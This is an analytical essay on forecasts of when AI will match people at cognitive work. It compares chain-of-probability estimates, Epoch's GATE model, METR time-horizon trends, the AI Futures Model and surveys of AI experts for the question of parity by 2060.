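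Later results have weakened Kannegieter's evidence on abstraction, which came partly from ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The best AI system scored 31% in late 2023, compared with 84% for people. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. Davidson had suggested in his reply that abstraction might improve with scale, although he also thought full automation might require new algorithms, for example for memory. AI evidently didn't need to reach parity with people to solve ARC, but the poor judgement of recent AI agents leaves room for a weaker version of Kannegieter's objection.

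### Multiplying a chain of necessary steps

A forecaster can also list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities, without running a simulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, do this for a demanding target: AI that does nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, deployed at scale by 2043. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

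| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
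| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" puts the probability at 0.4%. Davidson's median date for full automation is also 2043, so the two estimates seem to differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Part of the difference comes from the paper's target, which includes better robot bodies and enough chips to replace the whole workforce. AI could perform all human cognitive tasks without either. Leaving out the steps for robots and mass production raises the paper's estimate to 1.4%.

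The lowest probability, for running costs, depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times the 10¹⁶ that Davidson assumes for one copy of the AI. They think there is an 80% chance that AI will need computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. They also estimate that chips were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains in 2023 and will improve by no more than about two. AI would therefore have to run on roughly a thousandth of the computation they attribute to the brain.

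If their uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 17%, close to their 16%. Centring the same spread on Davidson's 10¹⁶ raises that chance to about 68% and the result for parity from 1.4% to about 6%. The result is still far below 50%, mostly because the first two steps have only a 24% chance of succeeding and the chance of avoiding every derailment is only 38%.

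Long chains of probabilities tend to give low answers, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. To get even odds from ten steps, a forecaster has to give each step an average probability of about 93%, which feels overconfident for almost any uncertain event. The multiplication is correct if every probability is conditional on the earlier steps and every step is necessary, but people can easily get either of these wrong.

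Forecasters may overlook alternative routes. Suppose one way of making AI learn quickly has a 40% chance of working, and an unrelated way also has a 40% chance. The chance that at least one works is 64% (1 − 0.6²), so a forecaster who considered only one would estimate 40%, which is more than a third too low.

They may also underestimate how much the steps have in common. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all succeed is 11%. But suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is 31%, because success at the early steps is a sign that progress is fast.

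Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided both mistakes. Their steps don't specify an algorithm, and they adjusted later probabilities to suit a world where AI was close to success. They expect companies in that world to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expect a higher risk of war and regulation as rival states and anxious workers react. One apparent exception is their figure for depressions, which they base on a general rate of one every 200 years. A world that has already avoided major wars and pandemics should have fewer depressions, but correcting for this could raise the final result from 0.40% to at most 0.42%.

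Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagree more seriously with Davidson about how much partly capable AI can help with the remaining work. In his model, each success makes the next one easier because AI helps improve chips and algorithms. They expect AI to help with robots, but they doubt that it will rapidly make computation cheaper, because the energy efficiency of chips is approaching physical limits. Their argument applies best to chips and much less to algorithms that could do the same work with less computation.

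### How the steps have fared since 2023

The deadline for most of the steps is 2043, so the results so far are partial. By the measurements described earlier, production of computing power is growing quickly, but robots are rarely cheap enough to compete with people. AI still can't learn on the job as a new employee does.

The evidence on running costs is mixed. The agents that attempted the two NeurIPS projects spent at most about $10 an hour on model usage, averaged over the six days allowed. But reviewers rejected their papers, so that isn't yet the cost of professional-quality work.

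Nothing has derailed progress so far. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 slowed some training but didn't stop the industry, and no war has shut down Taiwan's chip factories. If the risk were spread evenly over 20 years, getting through the first three and a half would raise the chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to about 45%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk to grow as AI improves, so the increase should be smaller.

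Moving the deadline from 2043 to 2060 changes the calculation a great deal, because it allows 17 more years for computation to get cheaper and learning to get faster. A five-year interruption that would make a forecast for 2043 wrong might make no difference to one for 2060. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expect much higher odds after 2043. To use their method against the 2060 claim, a sceptic would have to re-estimate every step and count only derailments that could last for decades.

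## Whether other forecasting models agree

Comparing the Full Takeoff Model with models that use different equations can test its structure, but only if those models are independent of it. If two models share an estimate from one source, an error in that estimate shifts both forecast dates in the same direction. The most important estimate here is the training requirement, which Davidson took from Cotra.

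### An economy that chooses its own investment

Davidson assumes growth rates for AI spending, while *GATE*, Epoch AI's model, calculates the optimal amount to spend. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, research on chips and research on algorithms, and splits the hardware between training AI and running it. The planner aims to get the most value from people's consumption over the long run, counting consumption a year from now as worth 5% less than consumption today.

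As in Davidson's model, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks. GATE starts with AI able to do 10% of them. Once the largest training run passes a threshold, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (C − S) ÷ (R − S)

In this model, the training requirement is 10^36.5 effective FLOP by default, and the threshold is about 10^30.5. If the largest run uses 10^33.5 effective FLOP, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, it produces AI that can do 55% of tasks. These include physical tasks, on the assumption that AI can do them without robots.

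The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces a newer model, reports that GATE's default inputs predict AI able to do everything in 2034. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* is more cautious, reporting that even with conservative inputs, the world economy could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, by about 2045. By the formula above, AI can do half of all tasks at about 10^33.2 FLOP, so AI that can do "most tasks" could still need three orders of magnitude more compute to do all of them.

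The 2034 date probably depends heavily on how much the planner spends. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 35 times what the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The planner invests this much because workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that. The model then predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They tried changing the model so that investors are uncertain about how much AI could automate and companies capture only part of the value of their research. Together these changes cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure.

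Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs are not the organization's own forecasts, and its *Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists calibrating the model to real data as future work. GATE is more useful for showing that an economy has good reason to pay for very large training runs if they will lead to full automation, but it doesn't show that competing companies would pay for them.

GATE also doesn't test how much computation parity takes. Its default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP and its range of 10^33 to 10^41 come from Bio Anchors. It takes the effective FLOP gap, the returns to chip research and the method for estimating the limits of chips from Davidson. Both models also assume that algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of research. This agreement is stronger evidence, because GATE takes the figure from a separate study of several areas of software.

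GATE's recommended settings also exclude the combination that came closest to overturning Davidson's result, a large requirement with a narrow gap. GATE defines the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest run at the start of 2025 and the requirement, with a recommended minimum of 40%. For a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP, that minimum gives a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

GATE's compute requirement may be too high because it appears to use Cotra's estimates without converting them to its own baseline. Her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, while GATE measures effective compute relative to those of 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, the conversion would lower the requirement 243-fold.

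On the other hand, choosing the highest requirement can make full automation very hard to reach. By default, chips can become at most 100,000 times as cost-efficient as in 2025, and algorithms at most 10,000 times as efficient. Letting AI think for longer can replace up to about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. Together, these gains can total about 11.5 orders of magnitude, slightly more than is needed to meet the default requirement. A requirement of 10⁴¹ is more than 15 orders of magnitude above the 2025 training run, so spending on training would have to grow about 6,000-fold to make up the difference.

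*GATE* sets no limit on data and acknowledges that this could make its dates too early. It also cites an estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ physical FLOP. The lower figure is about 20 times what xAI used for Grok 4. If the limit is that low, nearly all further progress in training would have to come from algorithms.

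### METR's time horizons

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, replaces Cotra's estimates with a trend in what AI can do. The trend comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in coding, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form,

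success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a task takes a person and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, which gives it an 80% time horizon of four hours. These horizons measure the difficulty of the work and not how long the AI takes, which may be much less.

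In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

METR has almost run out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each. Kokotajlo worried in the AI Futures Project's post that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027. He also pointed out that the people who did the longer tasks tended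 to be more skilled, and that a model's horizon can get shorter even though the model has improved at some tasks. This can happen if it improves only at short tasks, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and may fall to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether AI would need one of 100 years. The calculations here use a 50% horizon because it is easier to work with. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, and going from 16 hours to 100 working years takes between 13 and 14. At one doubling every 196 days, AI would reach one working year in about four years and 100 working years in a little over seven. To reach 100 working years by 2060, the horizon would have to double only once every two and a half years.

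But that is a long time to extend a trend. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend may continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series begins in 2019, so by this rule its trend could continue until about 2033. The project runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but acknowledges that they become less likely to match reality the further they go.

### Time horizons if computation grows more slowly

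In METR's simple extrapolation, the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed pace, whatever happens to investment. The AI Futures Project links the horizon to effective compute, so slower growth in computation delays its milestones. In its new model, the leading developer's computation and staff grow more slowly than in its previous one, which delays its main coding milestone by about a year. In a reply to a commenter, the AI Futures Project adds that growth slows further in later years. Simulations that don't reach the milestone early therefore take much longer to reach it.

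The slow paths to 2060 described earlier can be converted into horizons in a similar way, though the result is an illustrative calculation, not a published forecast. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year while the horizon doubled every 196 days, each tenfold increase in compute came with about 1.8 doublings of the horizon. In this calculation, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2026 to 2030, and training budgets then stop rising.

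| After 2030 | Growth in effective compute, 2026 to 2060 | 50% time horizon in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms each double every 2.5 years | 9.4 orders of magnitude | About 1,000 working years |
| Research budgets stop rising too | 5.2 orders of magnitude | About 5 working years |

AI reaches parity by 2060 even when research stagnates, if a horizon of one working year is enough. If parity requires a horizon of 100 working years, a long stagnation in research prevents it by 2060, as in the calculation based on Cotra's requirement. Both methods use the same measured growth in effective compute, but they estimate the distance to parity from different evidence.

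### From coding to every cognitive task

The AI Futures Project's model has three stages. The first ends with the *automated coder*, AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. The second ends with AI that matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself until it greatly surpasses people. During this stage it becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a somewhat higher standard than matching professionals.

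METR's trend sets the date for the first stage. The model bends the trend downwards as growth in computation and staff slows, and upwards as AI speeds up research. By default, it also assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The argument is that AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doublings would never produce. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moves from about 2029 to 2034 if the doublings stay steady, or to 2030 if they are steady and come every four months, as in recent data.

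The later stages have less data behind them. The group estimates how fast research taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. It describes the final step, from skill at AI research to skill at everything else, as very rough. Horizons also differ a lot between kinds of work. Well after METR measured horizons of 12 hours or more on coding, no model had finished any of the office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that take people longer than 163 minutes.

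Such a lag might close quickly. If the horizon for some kind of work is only a hundredth of the horizon for coding, AI is about seven doublings behind, which would take two to four years to make up at the doubling rates METR has measured. But this assumes that AI improves at the same rate in both kinds of work, and the model has no separate trend for work with little data or no automatic way to check the results.

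In December 2025, the model run with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030, apparently for the automated coder, and a 90% chance by 2062. He then allowed for data shortages and mistakes in the model, which moved his median to mid-2032 and his 90% date to 2085. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 80% by 2060. His probability for parity should be somewhat lower, because parity would come later than the automated coder. He gave a 60% chance that AI would go from the automated coder to far surpassing people in less than three years. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, though he used the term loosely.

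Their dates have since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason, according to the update, was the switch to METR's revised measurements. In its next update, the project reported slightly earlier dates again and a little more confidence in them.

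The group has also moved its forecasts later. With typical inputs, its previous model predicted AI that far outperforms human coders in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. About two of those five years come from lowering the estimate of how much AI contributes to research before that point. The old model ignored diminishing returns and had a bug that exaggerated AI's help. Such corrections matter much less to a forecast for 2060 than to one for 2027.

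The AI Futures Model is partly independent of Davidson's, because its dates don't depend on Cotra's comparisons with brains. However, both models treat progress as growth in effective compute, with AI speeding up the research, so both would be wrong if more computation and better algorithms stopped bringing new abilities.

### Whether the hardest task has a limit

All these models assume that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Korinek and Suh (2024) examine that assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to do each one. In their model, AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises exponentially over time. Whether AI can ever do every task then depends on how complex the hardest tasks are.

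In one case complexity has no upper limit, and ever smaller numbers of tasks lie further and further out. Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario uses a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of this kind. As the level rises exponentially, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year:

share of tasks left after t years = (1 − fraction taken over each year)ᵗ

If AI takes over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, about 17% of the original tasks are left after 34 years and 1% after 90, and the share never reaches zero. Davidson's "every" allows for a few obscure exceptions, so 1% might be close enough. But to go from 100% in 2026 to 1% in 2060, AI would have to take over nearly 13% of the remaining tasks every year.

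In the other case, complexity has a maximum, because a human brain does all the thinking and can perform only a limited amount of computation. AI then reaches 100% on a definite date. This is the better assumption for cognitive tasks, but it concerns the computation needed to *do* a task, whereas Davidson's thresholds concern the computation needed to *train* AI to do it. Training could take an enormous amount even if the trained system needs little computation to run.

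Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 5 years and within 20, a range they take from a May 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They choose the distribution of tasks to match those dates, so these two scenarios add no evidence for a date before 2060. In another of their scenarios, AI quickly automates a large share of work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Early progress looks much the same with or without this long tail, so rapid gains on easier tasks can't show which scenario is right.

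They do offer an answer to the objection that AI will create new kinds of work faster than it can learn them. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of small tasks that people already did, such as deciding what result they want and judging what comes back. If new jobs only recombine existing mental operations, a fixed list of tasks is less of a problem for cognitive work than it seems.

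### Reasoning from how long the search has taken

The most independent forecast is also the least favourable to the 2060 claim. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written two years before the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson set aside everything known about how AI works. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and learned each year only what resources had been spent and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a stricter target than matching professionals.

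As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains, the method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster starts with a guess for the first trial and lowers it after each failure:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

The chance for the first trial is 1/N, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how slowly the forecaster changes their mind. Davidson usually sets v to 1. The probability of at least one success in the next m trials is then

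m ÷ (N + n − 1 + m)

His central choice for the first year is 1/300. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/364. Six decades without success have lowered it by less than a fifth, because someone who expected the search to take centuries learns little from them. For the 16 years to the end of 2036 the formula gives 16/379, or about 4%. The same rule can be applied to 2060:

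| Chance in the first year | By 2036 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 4% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 38% |

The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability when one knows nothing else. Davidson rejects it here because it implies a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He prefers a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based on how often ambitious research programmes succeed and how rarely new technology transforms work. He admits that these choices are highly subjective.

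A year may be the wrong unit for a trial, since researchers try far more ideas in some years than in others. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would take place before 2036 than if each year counted as one. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when trials are based on researchers' work, and to 15% when they are based on computation.

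For his overall estimate, he gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for AGI being impossible. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. A straight line between those two points gives about 13% by 2060. His low inputs give 5% by 2100 and his high inputs give 35%, so AGI this century is unlikely even with the high inputs.

The estimate relies on an outdated assumption that spending on computation will rise to $1 billion by 2036 and then stay there. In 2023, Davidson expected the largest training run to cost about $4 billion by 2030. More spending would allow more trials and so raise the probability, but updating the assumption probably wouldn't bring the estimate close to the Full Takeoff Model's.

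The remaining difference comes from evidence that the 2021 method deliberately leaves out. The method counts a trial as failed if it doesn't produce AGI, whether AI can write most of a company's code or barely hold a conversation. Davidson lists this as a weakness and describes the output as a starting point that other evidence can change. To move from 13% to the Full Takeoff Model's 70%, a forecaster has to think the excluded evidence is about 16 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2060 as in one where it doesn't. Someone who thinks brain comparisons and benchmark trends provide almost no evidence about the hardest tasks should stay much closer to 13%.

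### How much the models share

The models have contributors in common as well as inputs. Davidson wrote both the most pessimistic forecast here and the Full Takeoff Model. Kokotajlo helped him with the post on takeoff and gave feedback on GATE. Erdil started GATE, but his own median for automating remote work is around 2045, about a decade later than GATE's default date. Barnett, whose Direct Approach avoids comparisons with brains, also worked on GATE.

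| Model | Target | What it shares with the Full Takeoff Model | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Full automation of cognitive work | – | Median 2043; roughly 70% by 2060 |
| GATE | AI able to do every task in the economy | Training requirement from Bio Anchors, effective FLOP gap, returns to chip research | 2034 with default inputs |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coder, then AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Effective compute, diminishing returns, AI's help with research | Lifland in December 2025, apparently for the automated coder: median mid-2032, roughly 80% by 2060 |
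| Korinek and Suh's scenarios | AI able to do every human task | Tasks ranked by computation | 5 or 20 years by assumption, or never |
| Semi-informative priors | AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | Author; growth in computation, in one version | 8% by 2036, about 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 |

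## What surveys of AI experts predict

Different forecasting models can rely on the same mistaken estimate, so it helps to compare them with the judgement of people who work on AI. Survey respondents can draw on anything they know, including obstacles that no model includes, but they don't have to explain how they arrived at their dates. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest-running series of these surveys, with AI researchers taking part in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

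AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone uses them for it.

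| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for this survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

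In the first two surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Since 2023 it has invited authors from six conferences and journals. To keep the survey short, it gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The 2016 dates are based on far fewer responses, 259 about HLMI and 97 about FAOL.

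A reader would conclude from the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) column alone that AI will probably be able to do everything by 2060, and from the full automation of labor (FAOL) column alone that it probably won't.

### Why "every task" gets an earlier date than "every occupation"

In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, and AI Impacts found a gap of more than 50 years every time. This is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they suggest several possible reasons.

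One is a difference in the instructions. Only the people who answered about HLMI had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for FAOL. If the two targets were otherwise the same, and a disruption would prevent automation entirely, then

P(FAOL by a given year) = (1 − chance of disruption) × P(HLMI by that year)

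In 2023, researchers on average gave a 20% probability to full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2051 and a little over 50% to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by the same year. For disruption alone to explain the gap, they would have to expect about a 60% chance of one serious enough to stop automation by then. Some may be that pessimistic, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the later dates given for full automation of labor (FAOL). Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract.

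Respondents may also have thought about physical work only when they considered occupations. This explanation is plausible for surgeons, but it doesn't fit well with the jobs respondents most often named as the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers apparently expect jobs like their own, which involve little physical work, to last longest.

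Finally, some respondents may have ignored the instruction and given the date when they expect machines to have replaced everyone. Adoption could easily add decades to their forecasts.

HLMI is the closer of the two to full cognitive parity, because it counts tasks, as Davidson does, and its date seems less likely to include the time needed for adoption. Taken literally, though, HLMI is harder to reach than parity, because it requires machines to do physical work as well and to do everything better than people, whereas parity requires AI only to match professionals at cognitive tasks. Respondents who took the definition literally should expect parity before HLMI. Those who were thinking mainly of desk work may have left out the judgement of Davidson's plumber, so parity could come later than the date they gave.

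### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Forecasts given as probabilities are much later than forecasts given as years, though both should describe the same belief. In 2023, people who gave years put the 50% point in 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it in 2057. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

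The same thing happens with narrower questions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, gives the example of retail sales. When asked for the chance that machines could do this job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. But among respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

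For the 2060 claim, the form of the question matters less than whether it asks about tasks or occupations. In both halves of the group asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the forecast probability reaches 50% before 2060, though only slightly before in one half.

### Reading off the chance by 2060

AI Impacts combines the answers into a single forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The curve, a gamma distribution, has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match all three answers. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly and found that the averages hardly changed.

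The method of combining individual experts' forecasts matters more. Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year to the average, although he has little confidence that it is better. He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations because he considers them two versions of one question. The figures in the last column of this table are estimates, made by drawing straight lines between his published points.

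| 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | about 56% |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | about 25% |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | about 34% |

The figure for HLMI is probably a few points too low, because the curve rises faster just after 2047 than it does later. His 50% date for FAOL is slightly earlier than the published 2116. If the curves from the 2024 survey have the same shape and have only shifted with their midpoints, the chance by 2060 is now about 60% for HLMI and a little over 30% for FAOL.

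Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In the pooled answers, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. Most gave very low probabilities for FAOL by 2060, and a minority with high ones pulled the average up to 25%. Respondents don't seem to know how divided they are, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

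Very few of the surveyed experts think full automation will never come. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years. Among people asked for the year with a 90% chance of full automation, the average answer was about a million years away, so at most about 1% of them can have answered "never". Experts who gave late dates therefore mostly expect a delay, not a permanent barrier.

The HLMI figure also depends on the assumption that science isn't badly disrupted. A 10% chance of a disruption that would delay HLMI past 2060 would lower the figure from 56% to about 50%. Adjusting for the difference between HLMI and parity would raise it again if respondents took the definition of HLMI literally, but nobody has measured by how much.

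### A panel with a narrower definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. The panel answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026, after more than a year of progress that respondents to the last AI Impacts survey hadn't seen.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI in these questions means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

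- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 ability, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job;
- running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote describes the target differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The first condition is demanding, since an AI that only matched the average lawyer would fail it. A system that met the standard also wouldn't count if the company that built it kept it to itself. In other ways the definition is easier to satisfy than Davidson's. It leaves out plumbing and nursing, and it allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job. The system can also cost four times as much as a person, though using it at that price would rarely be profitable.

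Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median estimate was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

People can easily misread 2050 as the year when experts think AGI is as likely as not. To get the actual chance by 2060, one has to combine the two answers:

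P(by 2060) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2060, if before 2100)

Since 2060 falls between the experts' 50% and 75% dates, the second factor is between 50% and 75%. Multiplying by 80% gives a chance of 40% to 60%, and a straight line between the two dates narrows this to about 53%. For superforecasters, the median year alone puts the chance between 40% and 80%. These figures are rough because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of each person's own product.

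By the same calculation, the probability the experts assign reaches 50% in about 2058, eight years after the date most people will remember from the survey.

Panellists were also predicting what the panel will say, which may differ from what AI can do. Experts might take years to agree that a system meets such a broad definition, so AGI could exist well before the forecast date. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute previously reported the result of a similar question as an unqualified probability, then corrected the wording after criticism. Under the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI most closely resembles a scenario of rapid progress. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, they would give no chance to a majority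 choosing it. The AGI question avoids this problem because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

### Much earlier dates on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus give far earlier dates. In July 2026, the site listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900.

The targets are lists of tests that one system has to pass. For weakly general AI, it must:

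- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns;
- do as well as a strong student in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The later date is for an AI system that can pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, score highly on a broad academic exam and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

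A system could pass all of these without being able to run a legal case or learn an unfamiliar job, so the dates are better read as forecasts of a step toward parity. If the second date is right, developers would have 27 years from then until 2060 to build a system that can perform every cognitive task. The forecast of 2032 is earlier than the panel's 2050 at least partly because the target is easier. The choice of forecasters may also contribute, since they choose which questions to answer and may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

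### Who answers

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacts don't reply. In 2023 it received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such response rates are normal. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, but implied a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A recent survey of AI researchers by another group had a 4% response rate.

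A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to prevent such a difference by paying respondents and describing the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress" in 2023. That year, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey.

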